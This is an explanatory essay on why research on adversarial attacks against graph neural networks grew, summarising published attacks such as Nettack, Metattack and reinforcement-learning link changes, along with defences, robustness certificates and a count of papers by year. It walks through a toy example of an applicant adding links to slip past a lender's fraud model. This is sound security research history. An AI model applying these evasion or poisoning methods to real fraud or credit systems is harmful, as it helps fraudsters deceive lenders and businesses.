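# Why research on attacks against graph neural networks grew, and what industrial use had to do with it

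## What graph neural networks are, how they can be attacked, and why the growth needs explaining

A graph neural network (GNN) is a machine-learning model for data made of linked items, such as bank accounts joined by payments, people joined by friendships, or atoms joined by chemical bonds. This structure is called a graph, the items are its nodes, and the links are its edges. Many machine-learning models predict something about an item from that item's data alone, while a GNN also uses data from the items linked to it. This often improves the prediction, but it also lets outsiders interfere with the prediction through the linked items.

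An adversarial attack is a deliberate change to a model's input or training data, meant to cause wrong predictions. Against a GNN, the change can be as small as a few new links. Researchers published the first attacks on GNNs and the first defences in 2018, a year after an attack on graph clustering (sorting nodes into groups). The literature then grew quickly. *Adversarial Attack and Defense on Graph Data* (Sun, Dou and colleagues, 2018) surveyed the early work, and a later revision refers to more than a hundred papers from three years.

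The usual explanation for the growth is that companies were starting to use GNNs in fraud detection, recommendation and other business systems, where people can gain by fooling them, so researchers looked for weaknesses. That may well be right, but researchers might give this reason in an introduction even if it wasn't their own, because attacks on fraud detection are easier to justify studying than attacks on a citation benchmark. Testing the explanation requires some understanding of how the models work and what an attacker has to do.

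### How a GNN uses a node's neighbours

Each node starts with a list of numbers, its features. For a bank account these might be its age, its balance and its number of payments. The model then updates every node's list in rounds, called layers. In a simple version, a layer averages a node's numbers with those of its neighbours:

$$h_v^{(l+1)} = \sigma\left( W^{(l)} \cdot \frac{1}{|N(v)|+1} \sum_{u \in N(v) \cup \{v\}} h_u^{(l)} \right)$$

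Here $h_v^{(l)}$ is the list of numbers for node $v$ after $l$ layers, and $N(v)$ is the set of its neighbours. $W^{(l)}$ is a table of weights that training adjusts, and $\sigma$ is a fixed function, usually one that turns negative numbers into zero. Many of the attack papers use the graph convolutional network, or GCN, which has the same form with a slightly different average. It divides each neighbour's contribution by $\sqrt{(d_u+1)(d_v+1)}$, where $d_u$ and $d_v$ are the numbers of links the two nodes have, so a neighbour with thousands of links counts for less.

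After two layers, a node's numbers depend on its neighbours' neighbours, and after $k$ layers, on everything within $k$ links. The order of the neighbours makes no difference, and the model uses the same weights for every node. *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (Bahi, 2026) explains that sharing weights lets one trained model run on graphs of any size or shape.

Most of the attack literature concerns node classification, the task of predicting a label for each node, such as "fraudulent" or "legitimate", when only some of the labels are known. Training adjusts the model's weights to reduce the loss, a number that measures how far the model's predictions are from the known labels. Usually the labelled and unlabelled nodes belong to a single graph, and the model trains with all the links in view and only some labels hidden. This is called the transductive setting, and it matters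 for attacks because the training data and the data to be classified are parts of the same graph.

Averaging over neighbours helps when linked nodes tend to be alike. In fraud detection, the links between accounts can reveal a ring of cooperating fraudsters that no single account would. But fraudsters also link themselves to legitimate accounts as a disguise, and Bahi points out that averaging then erases the signal the lender or bank is looking for.

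### A lender, an applicant and three new links

*Adversarial Attack on Graph Structured Data* (Dai, Li and colleagues, 2018), one of the first papers to attack GNNs, illustrates the problem with credit prediction. If a model has learned that people who know many high-credit users tend to have high credit, a criminal can appear creditworthy by connecting to such users on Facebook or LinkedIn, which costs almost nothing.

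In a made-up example, a lender gives every account a risk score between 0 and 1, and flags an applicant when the mean score of the applicant and their contacts is at least 0.5. This is a very simple GNN, with one layer, one number per node and no weights. The applicant scores 0.9 and has two contacts, who score 0.7 and 0.5. The applicant then adds links to accounts that score 0.1.

| New links | Calculation | Mean | Result |
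|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.1 / 3 | 0.70 | flagged |
| 1 | 2.2 / 4 | 0.55 | flagged |
| 2 | 2.3 / 5 | 0.46 | passes |
| 3 | 2.4 / 6 | 0.40 | passes |

With three new links the mean has fallen from 0.70 to 0.40 and the applicant is through, although their own score is still 0.9.

The perturbation budget is the limit on how many links or features an attacker may change. In this toy case, a budget of three links is more than enough, and a budget of one is provably too small. Adding a link to an account with a perfect score of 0 would still leave a mean of 2.1 / 4, or 0.525, and dropping either of the existing contacts would leave the mean at 0.70 or higher. A proof that no change within a stated budget can alter a given prediction is called a robustness certificate. Such proofs are much harder to obtain for a real GNN, with many layers and thousands of nodes.

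Adding links to get past a trained model is an evasion attack, in which the attacker changes the data the model is applied to. In a poisoning attack, the attacker changes the training data. Suppose the lender had learned its threshold of 0.5 from past loans, as the midpoint between the average neighbourhood mean of borrowers who defaulted (0.8) and that of borrowers who repaid (0.2). An attacker could take out small loans through risky-looking accounts and repay them all. It would take many loans to raise the repayers' average to 0.64, but the threshold would then be 0.72, and the applicant would pass at 0.70 without any new links.

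The example has so far assumed that three low-risk strangers will accept a link. If they won't, the applicant can open three new accounts, keep their records clean for a while and link to those. This is node injection, which adds new nodes without changing existing links. It also suits systems where attackers can add data but not delete it. *A Survey of Adversarial Learning on Graph* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an online shop, where users can always buy more items but can't remove past purchases from the records.

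The attacker also does not have to change the target's own links. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data* (Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann, 2018) distinguishes the nodes an attacker wants the model to misclassify from the nodes the attacker controls. A fraudster who has hijacked a few accounts might alter them to change the model's prediction for another account that the fraudster cannot access. If the network has two or more layers, the hijacked accounts do not have to be direct contacts of the target.

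How easy the attack is depends heavily on how much the attacker knows. A white-box attacker knows the whole model, which in this example means the averaging rule, the threshold and everybody's scores, and can calculate in advance that two added links are enough. A gray-box attacker knows part of the model or its training data, and can use that knowledge to train a substitute, called a surrogate model, and plan an attack on it that may also work on the real model. A black-box attacker can at most query the model. In the loan example, this would mean applying, being refused, adding a link and applying again, and the third application would succeed.

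Researchers define these categories differently. *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* (Ngo, Alom and colleagues, 2026) gives a gray-box attacker the training data and the labels. Chen and colleagues use the term for an attacker who knows only the model's architecture. Dai and colleagues subdivide the black-box case by whether the model returns a confidence score or only a label, and by whether the attacker may query the item they want misclassified. Two "gray-box" or "black-box" results may therefore involve different kinds of attacker.

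A threat model states these assumptions about what the attacker wants, what they know and what they can change. The lender's threat model might assume that the attacker wants one application approved, can apply as often as they like but sees only the decision, and can add up to three links but delete none. A different attacker might want to make the lender's predictions much less accurate in general, and a defence that works against one of these attackers may do little against the other. The attacker may also know about the defence. If the lender begins to ignore links less than a month old, an applicant who has heard about the rule will make the links two months ahead. An attack designed with knowledge of the defence is called an adaptive attack, and testing a defence only against attackers who know nothing about it is a rather weak test.

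### The attack as an optimisation problem

Sun and colleagues wrote the attacks down in one general form, which in slightly simplified notation is

$$\max_{\hat{G} \in \Phi(G)} \; \sum_{i \in T} L\big(f_{\theta^*}(i, \hat{G}),\, y_i\big) \quad \text{where} \quad \theta^* = \arg\min_{\theta} \sum_{j \in S} L\big(f_{\theta}(j, G'),\, y_j\big)$$

$G$ is the original graph, $\hat{G}$ the changed one, and $\Phi(G)$ the set of all graphs that the attacker can reach within the budget. $T$ is the set of target nodes, and $S$ is the set of labeled nodes that the model trains on. $f_\theta(i, G)$ is the model's prediction for node $i$, and $y_i$ is the correct label. On the left side, the attacker picks the permitted graph that maximizes the loss $L$ on the targets, meaning the model is most wrong about them. On the right side, the model's weights $\theta^*$ come from training on some graph $G'$.

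Evasion and poisoning differ only in $G'$, the graph used for training. In an evasion attack, $G' = G$. The model was trained on the clean graph, so its weights are fixed while the attacker searches for an input that the model gets wrong. In a poisoning attack, $G' = \hat{G}$, so each graph the attacker considers would have led to different weights. To score one candidate change exactly, the attacker would have to retrain the model. This nested optimisation takes a lot of computation, so attackers mostly use approximations.

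The budget itself is a count. If $A_{uv}$ is 1 when nodes $u$ and $v$ have a link and 0 when they don't, and $X_{ui}$ is feature $i$ of node $u$, Zügner and colleagues require

$$\sum_{u<v} |A_{uv} - \hat{A}_{uv}| + \sum_{u,i} |X_{ui} - \hat{X}_{ui}| \le \Delta$$

In the lending example three new links make the left side 3.

Zügner and colleagues argued that poisoning is the realistic case for node classification, because in the transductive setting the model is trained on the same graph that the attacker has changed. It is less clear whether retraining helps the attacker or the defender. Chen and colleagues wrote that poisoning mostly works poorly, since the retrained model partly makes up for the damage. But when Ngo and colleagues ran seven attacks on an undefended GCN for Cora, a small graph of citations between papers, each attack caused slightly more errors after retraining than before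 it. This is only weak evidence against Chen and colleagues' claim, because the differences were a few percentage points or less and retraining by itself may flip some borderline predictions.

### What did not carry over from images

By 2018 researchers had spent several years attacking image-recognition models. The standard method computes the gradient of the loss, which is how the loss would change if each pixel became slightly brighter or darker, and then shifts every pixel slightly in the direction that increases the loss. The altered picture looks the same to a person, but the model gets it wrong.

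A link in a graph either exists or doesn't, so an attacker can't follow a gradient directly by changing a link by, say, 0.03. Trying every combination of changes is also infeasible. A graph of 2,000 nodes, which is small by company standards, has about two million pairs of nodes, and there are more than $10^{18}$ ways to choose three of those pairs. One workaround is to treat links as fractional during the calculation, rank the possible changes by the size of their gradients, and add or delete the whole links at the top of the ranking. The best fractional direction isn't guaranteed to give the best whole links, but in practice this method often works well enough.

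The other difficulty was defining an "imperceptible" change. For an image, a limit on how much each pixel may change is a reasonable proxy for what people won't notice. Nobody looks at a graph with a million nodes, so it isn't obvious what the equivalent limit should be. Researchers commonly count changed links, but the count can mislead. Three new links are negligible in a graph with millions of them, yet they take the applicant from two contacts to five, which a loan officer might well notice. Zügner and colleagues added a statistical test requiring the changed graph to keep roughly the same distribution of links per node as the original. Dai and colleagues considered what would look odd in a friendship network, such as a burst of new friends or a new friend with no acquaintances in common, and restricted the attacker to a few changes close to the target. These proposals are sensible, but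 they are guesses about what a defender would check. Sun and colleagues found no clear account of how to set the attacker's costs.

A third difference was that changing one node in a graph can alter the predictions for many others, whereas an image classifier handles each picture separately. Zügner and colleagues thought this could make graph models either more or less robust. Predictions that draw on many nodes might be steadier because the other nodes outweigh one false item, or the false item might spread its effect through the links. This was an open scientific question regardless of whether any company was using the models.

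### Four explanations for the growth

More than one of these can be true, and they overlap in places.

The usual explanation is that companies started using GNNs, and researchers studied attacks because they saw what a fraudster could do to these systems. This explanation would gain support if companies adopted GNNs before the papers appeared, if the attackers in the papers could do roughly what real fraudsters can do, and if companies contributed staff, data or reports of actual attacks.

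Research on attacks may also have grown simply because GNN research as a whole did. The field expanded enormously, and Bahi covers twelve areas of application, from drug discovery to weather forecasting. If papers on attacks kept a steady share of all GNN papers, that would favour this explanation. Industry might still have played a part, because commercial use may have contributed to the growth of GNN research in general, but a particular worry about attacks would explain little of the increase.

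Another possible explanation is that graph researchers borrowed a research programme from image recognition. According to Sun and colleagues, image researchers first discovered that small changes fool the models, then developed faster attacks, attacks that need less knowledge, defences, and finally adaptive attacks that broke the defences. Anyone who knew that sequence could write the corresponding papers about graphs. Evidence for this explanation would be graph papers that followed the same steps in the same order with borrowed methods, and perhaps made the same mistakes. Ngo and colleagues repeat a warning that graph researchers had not yet learned the "bitter lesson" of image research about testing defences too gently.

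Another possible explanation is that this research was easy to start. According to Ngo and colleagues, most of the early attacks used graphs with fewer than 5,000 nodes, and Chen and colleagues had already listed small graphs among the field's limitations. Work at that scale needs no industrial partner or unusual computing power. It would be evidence for this explanation if many papers came from groups without access to company data and tested attacks on the same few public graphs. Ease of entry could explain why so many people took up the idea of attacking GNNs, though it hardly explains where the idea came from.

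## The first attacks, defences and guarantees, 2017 to 2020

The idea of attacking GNNs came mainly from image research. In 2017 a team disrupted a system for clustering internet domains by adding noise to its graph of look-ups, but Zügner and colleagues pointed out that the team had no principled way of generating attacks. Image researchers had such methods, and in 2018 two groups working in parallel looked for equivalents for graphs. Both also mentioned fraudsters. Most of the papers described below worked on a problem that an earlier paper had left open.

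### Nettack: attacking one node at a time

Zügner and colleagues tested their attack, Nettack, on three public graphs. Cora-ML has 2,810 scientific papers joined by 7,981 citations, Citeseer has 2,110 papers and 3,757 citations, and PolBlogs has 1,222 political blogs and 16,714 hyperlinks. In the citation graphs, a node's features record which words occur in the paper, and the model predicts the paper's topic. The attacker tries to make the model misclassify one chosen node. The attacker knows the whole graph, the features and the training labels, but not the model, which makes this a gray-box attack.

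The attacker first trains a surrogate. A two-layer GCN applies a nonlinear function between its layers, which makes the effect of a changed link awkward to calculate. Zügner and colleagues left that function out, and the two tables of weights then merge into one:

$$Z = \hat{A}^2 X W$$

Here $X$ holds the features, $\hat{A}$ is the GCN's table of averaging weights (squared because there are two layers), and each row of $Z$ contains one node's class scores. The attacker trains $W$ on the clean graph and then keeps it fixed.

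Next, the attacker scores every permitted change by how far it moves the target node $v_0$ towards a wrong class:

$$s = \max_{c \neq c_{\text{old}}} Z_{v_0,c} - Z_{v_0,c_{\text{old}}}$$

If $s$ is above zero, the surrogate misclassifies the target. The attacker calculates $s$ for each link they could add or delete and each feature they could switch, makes the change with the highest score, and repeats the process on the altered graph until the budget runs out. This greedy search can miss changes that only work in combination. Recomputing $\hat{A}^2$ for every candidate would take far too long, but a changed link affects only a small part of the table, and Zügner and colleagues derived a formula that updates each affected entry in constant time. Finally, the researchers train a new GCN on the altered graph and check whether it classifies the target correctly.

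Two tests restrict the attacker's changes to keep them from being noticed. The test for links compares the number of links per node before and after the attack. It fits one curve to both sets of numbers together, then a separate curve to each, and rejects the change if the separate curves fit better by more than a tiny margin. The margin is so small that two random samples from the same distribution would fail the test 95% of the time. The test for features lets the attacker add a word to a paper only if that word tends to appear alongside the words already there. In papers on neural networks, the words that the attack changed most often included "david" without this test and "bayesian" with it. A reader would find "bayesian" much less odd.

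The budget was the target's number of links plus two. The table gives the share of target nodes that the GCN still classified correctly after training on the altered graph.

| Attack | Cora-ML | Citeseer | PolBlogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| Random new links to nodes of other classes | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| Gradient method from image research | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.41 |
| Nettack | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
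| Nettack, changing only five neighbours of the target | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.86 |

Nettack fooled the GCN on nearly every target, though the budget was generous. For a paper with six links, about the average for Cora-ML, the budget allowed eight changes, and even random links did a lot of damage at that level. The strict test on links does little to limit such changes, because one paper going from six links to fourteen barely affects the overall distribution of link counts. But Nettack often needed less than the full budget, and about three changes were enough, on average, to fool the surrogate.

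The gradient method came close to Nettack on both citation graphs, and the gap was large only on PolBlogs. This was better than one might expect, because Zügner and colleagues thought gradients were a poor guide on graphs and plotted cases in which the gradient had the wrong sign.

The last row describes the fraudster with a few hijacked accounts, who can't change the account they want the model to misjudge. This attack was far weaker and required more knowledge. Attackers who changed the target directly could do serious damage after seeing only a tenth of the graph, while those who worked through its neighbours needed to see about three-quarters of it.

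Zügner and colleagues proposed future work on more robust models and on tasks other than node classification. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graphs* (2020), a survey, lists Nettack's high time complexity as an obstacle on large graphs, although Zügner and colleagues had calculated that its running time grows only linearly with the number of changes.

### Learning to attack from the model's answers

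Nettack requires the training labels, but Dai and colleagues considered an attacker who sees only the model's predictions. Their main attack uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and reward. The program adds or deletes links one at a time and receives a reward of 1 at the end if the classifier is wrong, or −1 if it is still right. It chooses each link by picking one end and then the other, which on a graph of 2,000 nodes means about 4,000 options per link instead of two million pairs. Because the program trains on many cases together, it can afterwards propose changes for new cases without querying the classifier.

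The first experiment used 15,000 random graphs, each made of one, two or three separate pieces, and a GNN that had to count the pieces. The task is artificial, but a simple program can count the pieces exactly, so the researchers could check that an attack had fooled the model without changing the right answer. No such check exists for loan applicants, because someone who really does acquire a circle of reliable borrowers might be a better risk. On graphs of 15 to 20 nodes, a GNN with three layers had an accuracy of 98.2%. Random changes reduced it to 92.3%, and the learned attack reduced it to 41.9%. A GNN with five layers still had an accuracy of 91.3% under the learned attack.

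The second experiment was on node classification with a GCN. The attacker could delete only one link, no more than two steps from the target, and the model was not retrained. On Cora, accuracy fell from 81.0% to 71.2%. Deleting a random link gave 78.5%, and trying every possible deletion gave 70.7%, so the learned attack was close to the best possible under these limits. The drop was smaller than Nettack's, but the experiments are hardly comparable, because one deletion is a far smaller change than eight additions and deletions.

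Dai and colleagues tested their attack on three citation graphs and a graph of one day's transactions at an e-commerce company. The transaction graph had 2.4 million nodes (buyers, sellers and credit cards) and 8.1 million links, and the GCN had to tell normal transactions from abnormal ones. The learned attack deleted one link per target and reduced accuracy from 88.7% to 85.4%, while the best possible deletions would have reduced it to 85.2%. A drop of three points could mean a lot of money for a company with that many transactions. However, the experiment differs from the example in the paper's introduction, where a criminal gains credit by adding contacts. A fraudster can't delete a transaction from the company's records, and could at most have avoided making it.

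Others soon worked on this mismatch. *Graph Reinforcement Learning for Combinatorial Optimization* (2024), a survey, reports that Yiwei Sun and four co-authors used Dai and colleagues' learning method to inject new nodes, arguing that this was more realistic than altering existing links. A later attack, ReWatt, outperformed Dai and colleagues' original attack.

Dai and colleagues also tried a defence that required little compute: dropping random links during training. It recovered about one percentage point. They named better defences as future work, as Zügner and colleagues had.

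### Poisoning the whole model

Both 2018 attacks targeted one node at a time. In *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning*, Zügner and Günnemann (2019) instead tried to reduce a model's overall performance. The survey *Deep Learning on Graphs* (2018) credits them as the first to study this kind of attack. They also addressed the nested optimisation problem of poisoning, which Nettack had avoided by using a surrogate model with fixed weights.

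Their solution was to treat training itself as one long calculation and differentiate through it. Each training step adjusts the weights a little:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \alpha \nabla_{\theta} L_{\text{train}}(f_{\theta_t}(G))$$

Since every step uses the graph $G$, the final weights $\theta_T$ depend on $G$ as well, and the chain rule gives the effect of each link on the final loss $L$. This is called a meta-gradient, a term from research on tuning the settings of learning algorithms. In effect the graph becomes one more setting, and the attacker tunes it to make the result bad. Each pair of nodes gets the score

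$$S(u,v) = (1 - 2A_{uv}) \, \frac{\partial L}{\partial A_{uv}}$$

where the factor in brackets is 1 if the attacker would be adding the link and −1 if they would be deleting it. The attacker makes the change with the highest score, retrains the surrogate for 100 steps and repeats.

The attacker doesn't know the correct labels of the nodes they want the model to misclassify. In Zügner and Günnemann's attack, the attacker therefore trains their own model on the known labels and treats its predictions for the other nodes as correct. As with Nettack, the attacker knows the graph, the features and the training labels, but not the model under attack.

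When the attack could change up to 5% of the links, about 400 on Cora-ML, the GCN's error rate rose from 16.6% to 24.5% on Cora-ML, from 28.5% to 34.6% on Citeseer and from 6.4% to 22.5% on PolBlogs. A baseline attack that randomly deletes links within classes and adds links between them raised the error rate on Cora-ML to only 18.0%, even though it had all the correct labels. On Citeseer, the attacked GCN was less accurate than a simple model that ignores the links.

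The researchers then separated the damage to the data from the damage to the model, using a poisoned version of Cora-ML with a quarter of its links changed. A GCN trained on the clean graph was 85% accurate on that graph and 83% accurate on the poisoned one. A GCN trained on the poisoned graph was only 52% accurate, even on the clean one. So the attack, now usually called Metattack, works almost entirely by spoiling the training. A company that trains a model on old, checked data and then applies it to new data would therefore have little to fear from these particular changes, although other changes might still do harm.

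Computing the exact meta-gradient takes a lot of memory because the attacker has to store every training step. Zügner and Günnemann offered approximations that need less memory, but the largest graph they attacked had about 20,000 nodes, less than a hundredth the size of the e-commerce graph. They also kept Nettack's test on the number of links per node and found that it hardly weakened the attack. Harmful changes may be hard to detect, or the test may measure the wrong thing.

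About 80% of the changes added links, mostly between nodes of different classes. This pattern does not fully explain the harm, since the random baseline followed it too and did much less damage. Zügner and Günnemann also compared the added links with ordinary ones on other properties, such as the previous distance between the two nodes, and found only slight differences. They ended by asking what makes these links so destructive, because the answer might help to detect them.

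### Defences that looked for traces of the attacks

In *Adversarial Examples on Graph Data*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2019) based a defence on the features of linked nodes. Nettack had caused a GCN to misclassify one node with a confidence of 0.998. When they let the model adjust the weight of each link during training, it classified the node correctly with a confidence of 0.912 and gave low weights to most of the links between nodes with little in common.

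They measured what two nodes have in common with the Jaccard similarity, which for two papers is the number of words that occur in both divided by the number that occur in at least one:

$$J_{u,v} = \frac{M_{11}}{M_{01} + M_{10} + M_{11}}$$

$M_{11}$ counts the words in both papers, and $M_{01}$ and $M_{10}$ count those in only one of them. In one case, Nettack's target had three links. The attack deleted a link to a paper with a similarity of 0.113 and added links to two papers that shared no words with the target. This fits how a GCN works, since adding a very different neighbour shifts every number in the target's average, whereas changing one word shifts only one.

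The defence therefore deletes every link between nodes whose similarity is zero before training begins. Wu and colleagues tested it on 40 target nodes per graph. After Nettack, an undefended GCN classified 2.5% of them correctly. With the defence, it classified 60% correctly on Cora-ML and 77.5% on Citeseer, and the results against three other attacks were similar or better. Accuracy on clean data barely changed (80.7% instead of 80.9% on Cora-ML), and training took a few seconds longer.

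The defence is attractive because it is simple, but its simplicity is also a weakness. An attacker who knows the rule can evade it by linking only to papers that share at least one word with the target, though none of the four attacks in the test did this on purpose. The defence also can't be used on graphs like PolBlogs, which has links but no features. *DefenseVGAE* (2020), which proposes another defence, also objects to the need for features.

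Wu and colleagues also proposed an attack in the same paper, which reopened the dispute about gradients. A function's slope at one point can be misleading when the input has to jump. For example, the function that turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged may have a slope of 0 at 0, yet its value rises by 1 when the input goes from 0 to 1. Wu and colleagues therefore averaged the gradient over a series of steps between "no link" and "link", about 20 in their illustration. The plain gradient attack left 4% of targets on Cora-ML and 6% on Citeseer correctly classified, while the averaged version left 0% and 1%. The averaging technique and the underlying attacks came from image research, as did the general idea of the defence. Wu and colleagues cited image defences that smooth or compress a picture before classifying it, on the grounds that neighbouring pixels are normally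 similar.

Entezari and colleagues based another defence on their observation that Nettack mainly affects the fine detail of the table of links. Any such table is a sum of simple patterns, and numbers called singular values measure how much each pattern contributes. Nettack's changes showed up in the patterns with low values, so the defence rebuilds the graph from only the strongest patterns. This can also remove ordinary links that are part of the fine detail, and in the experiments for *DefenseVGAE* the method did not always perform well on clean data.

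Jin, Ma and colleagues (2020) combined these ideas in *Graph Structure Learning for Robust Graph Neural Networks* and studied Metattack. They found that it, too, links nodes with very different features. It also quickly raises the rank of the table of links, the number of independent patterns in it. A graph of close communities has a low rank because members of a community tend to have similar neighbours, and links between communities disrupt this similarity. Deleting the attacker's links lowered the rank faster than deleting normal ones.

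Their defence, Pro-GNN, learns a new table $S$ to replace the suspect table $A$:

$$\min_{S} \; \|A - S\|_F^2 + \alpha \|S\|_1 + \beta \|S\|_* + \frac{\lambda}{2} \sum_{i,j} S_{ij} \left( \frac{x_i}{\sqrt{d_i}} - \frac{x_j}{\sqrt{d_j}} \right)^2$$

The term $\|A - S\|_F^2$ keeps the new graph close to the old one. $\|S\|_1$ adds up the entries, which favours a graph with few links, and $\|S\|_*$ adds up the singular values, which favours a low rank. The last term penalises links between nodes with different features $x_i$ and $x_j$, adjusted for their numbers of links $d_i$ and $d_j$. The constants $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\lambda$ set the relative weights of the terms. Jin and colleagues thought that cleaning the graph before training might produce a graph that suits the model badly, so Pro-GNN alternates between training the GCN on $S$ and adjusting $S$, partly to reduce the GCN's loss.

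Jin and colleagues reported clearly better accuracy than earlier defences, even on heavily altered graphs. But they assumed that the attacker changes links, not features, and their method needs a number for every pair of nodes. The e-commerce graph of Dai and colleagues would require more than five trillion numbers, so the defence could not have run on it without major changes.

*GNNGuard* (Zhang and Zitnik, 2020) responded to the same pattern of unlike neighbours, but did not delete all the suspect links in advance. At each layer, the method compares the lists of numbers that currently represent two linked nodes, reduces the link's weight if they differ, and cuts the link if they differ a lot. It also carries over some of the weighting from the previous layer to keep the weights stable during training. Because it compares nodes at every layer, it can use what the model has learned about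 them, not just which words they share. Like the method of Wu and colleagues, though, it needs some relationship between features and links.

Each of these defences became a target for later attacks. *GANI* (2022), an attack that injects new nodes, reduced accuracy on Cora from 83.6% to 78.4% against the similarity rule of Wu and colleagues, while five older attacks reduced it to no lower than 81.5%. The paper on *AHSG* (2024), another attack, describes the early defences as responses to the characteristics of attacks, and tests AHSG against the similarity rule, the low-rank method and Pro-GNN. Researchers have also kept using the early attacks. *Exploiting Meta-Learning-based Poisoning Attacks for Graph Link Prediction* (2025) applies the meta-gradient to models that predict missing links, and Ngo and colleagues included Nettack in their 2026 benchmark. With public graphs, public code and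 an established set of attacks and defences to test against, a researcher could write the next paper without any input from a company. *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* (2023) later used adaptive attacks to test whether the defences worked.

### Proofs that no attack exists

A defence that survives four attacks may fall to a fifth. Robustness certificates were supposed to end this, because they also cover attacks that nobody has thought of. Suppose the model correctly assigns node $v$ to class $y$. In the notation of the general attack problem, its worst-case margin is

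$$m = \min_{\hat{G} \in \Phi(G)} \; \min_{c \neq y} \big( f_\theta(v, \hat{G})_y - f_\theta(v, \hat{G})_c \big)$$

where $f_\theta(v, \hat{G})_c$ is the score for class $c$. If $m$ is above zero, no permitted change can alter the prediction. Calculating $m$ exactly is as hard as finding the best possible attack, so researchers calculate a number that is certain to be no higher than $m$. If even that number is above zero, the prediction is safe. If it is below zero, nobody knows.

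The lender with the threshold of 0.5 shows how this uncertainty arises. With one changed link, the applicant's mean could fall no lower than 0.525. But the lender might take a shortcut and calculate the lowest possible total and the highest possible number of people separately. Dropping the riskier contact cuts the total from 2.1 to 1.4, and adding a contact gives four people, so the shortcut gives a mean of 1.4 / 4 = 0.35, which is below the threshold. No single change can do both, so one change still can't get the applicant approved, but the shortcut can't prove it.

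Zügner and Günnemann published the first certificates for GCNs later in 2019, in *Certifiable Robustness and Robust Training for Graph Convolutional Networks*. These covered changes to the nodes' features, with one limit for each node and another for the whole graph, and assumed that the links stayed the same. The nonlinear function between layers made the worst case hard to find, so they replaced it with linear bounds that contain all its possible values, which gave a problem that standard methods can solve. They also used the resulting bound on the worst case during training, so that they could certify more of the models' predictions.

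That left out the links, which most attackers were changing. Bojchevski and Günnemann (2019), in *Certifiable Robustness to Graph Perturbations*, covered link changes, but for models in which a node's prediction is a weighted average over other nodes. The weights come from random walks that keep returning to the node where they began. This structure allowed them to find the worst set of link changes exactly if the number of changes at each node was limited. An additional limit on the whole graph made the problem much harder, so they computed a bound instead. The result did not apply to the ordinary GCN, for which the 2019 proof assumed fixed links. Both proofs concerned evasion, although the strongest attack that year was a poisoning attack.

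By 2025, certificates covered more kinds of attack. *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues, 2025) covered attackers who falsify training labels, using a mathematical description of very wide networks. *AGNNCert* (Li and Wang, 2025) covered changes to links, nodes and features together. It splits the graph into parts, has the model classify the node from each part, and takes a vote. If each changed link affects only one part and the vote is 20 to 10, four changes can make it 16 to 14 at worst, so the prediction stands. The guarantee applies only to the voting system, so a company would have to replace its model with one that processes the graph in pieces, and would probably lose some accuracy.

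Günnemann co-wrote the papers on Nettack, Metattack and both 2019 certificates. Work on attacks raised questions for work on defences, and vice versa, within one small circle of researchers as well as between rival groups.

### Attackers with less knowledge, and data from companies

Ma, Ding and Mei (2020), in *Towards More Practical Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks*, objected that earlier papers assumed too powerful an attacker. On a social network, an attacker might control a few bot accounts but not those of celebrities, and wouldn't see the platform's model. Their attacker could alter only 1% of the nodes, and none of the 10% with the most links (30% in a stricter version). The attacker knew the graph but not the model's weights or predictions. They tested this evasion attack, which altered node features, on the citation graphs Cora, Citeseer and Pubmed.

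Without the model, the attacker has to work out from the graph alone which nodes matter most. Ma and colleagues showed that, under some simplifying assumptions, a node's influence on the loss is proportional to

$$I_i = \sum_{j} [M^L]_{ji}$$

where $[M^L]_{ji}$ is the probability that a random walk of $L$ steps from node $j$ ends at node $i$. So the best nodes to alter are those where many random walks end up. In practice this raised the loss a great deal but soon stopped producing more errors. Their explanation was that influential nodes close to each other tend to affect the same targets, and a node that the model already gets wrong can't be counted twice. They therefore chose nodes one at a time, skipping the neighbours of nodes they had already chosen and ignoring targets that the model probably already got wrong.

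The largest drop came on Cora with a seven-layer model called JK-Net, from 86.2% to 52.7%. Changing random nodes in the same way reduced it to 68.8%, so about half the drop did not depend on choosing the nodes well. An ordinary two-layer GCN dropped only from 85.6% to 78.5%, and picking the permitted nodes with the most links worked equally well against it.

The attack also relied on some knowledge of the model, although the attacker was assumed to have none. Every altered node received the same change to 2% of its features, and the researchers used the model's gradients, averaged over all nodes, to choose the features and the direction of change. They argued that a real attacker would know this from experience, as a spammer might know which words look suspicious. That is plausible, but they could not test it on citation data, where individual features had no clear meaning. *Adversarial Attack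 on Graph Neural Networks as An Influence Maximization Problem* (Ma, Deng and Mei, 2021) returned to the same type of attacker, and this time gave the broad deployment of GNNs as a reason for the work.

The constraints on bots and celebrities came from thinking about real platforms, which is some evidence that industrial use shaped the questions. But among the attacks, the defences and the 2019 certificates, only the paper by Dai and colleagues used records from a business, and four of its seven authors listed the payments company Ant Financial as an affiliation. The other papers used public research graphs, mostly of citations, where nobody has much to gain from a wrong prediction. Dai and colleagues attacked a standard GCN and did not say that the e-commerce company used this model. Researchers therefore had data from one company from the start, but none of these papers showed an attack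 on a GNN that a business was running.

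## How many papers appeared, and where

The early papers came from a handful of teams. The best record of how far the subject spread beyond them is a public online list kept by Jintang Li, a co-author of Chen and colleagues' 2020 survey, and others. The list began in July 2019, according to its record in an index of such lists (Ecosyste.ms' *Awesome Graph Adversarial Learning*), so the curators had to look back for papers from 2017 and 2018. It has 404 entries, nearly all with a venue, year and type.

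| Year | Papers | Growth factor | Attacks | Defences | Certificates | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 2 | – | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2018 | 11 | 5.5 | 8 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 2019 | 46 | 4.2 | 17 | 22 | 2 | 5 |
| 2020 | 99 | 2.2 | 36 | 45 | 7 | 11 |
| 2021 | 129 | 1.3 | 57 | 54 | 5 | 13 |
| 2022 | 98 | 0.8 | 47 | 39 | 1 | 11 |
| 2023 | 19 | 0.2 | 6 | 8 | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 404 | | 173 | 169 | 19 | 43 |

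The growth factor is each year's total divided by the previous year's. The last column covers surveys, software, studies of how stable GNNs are when a graph changes slightly, and a few papers that fit nowhere else.

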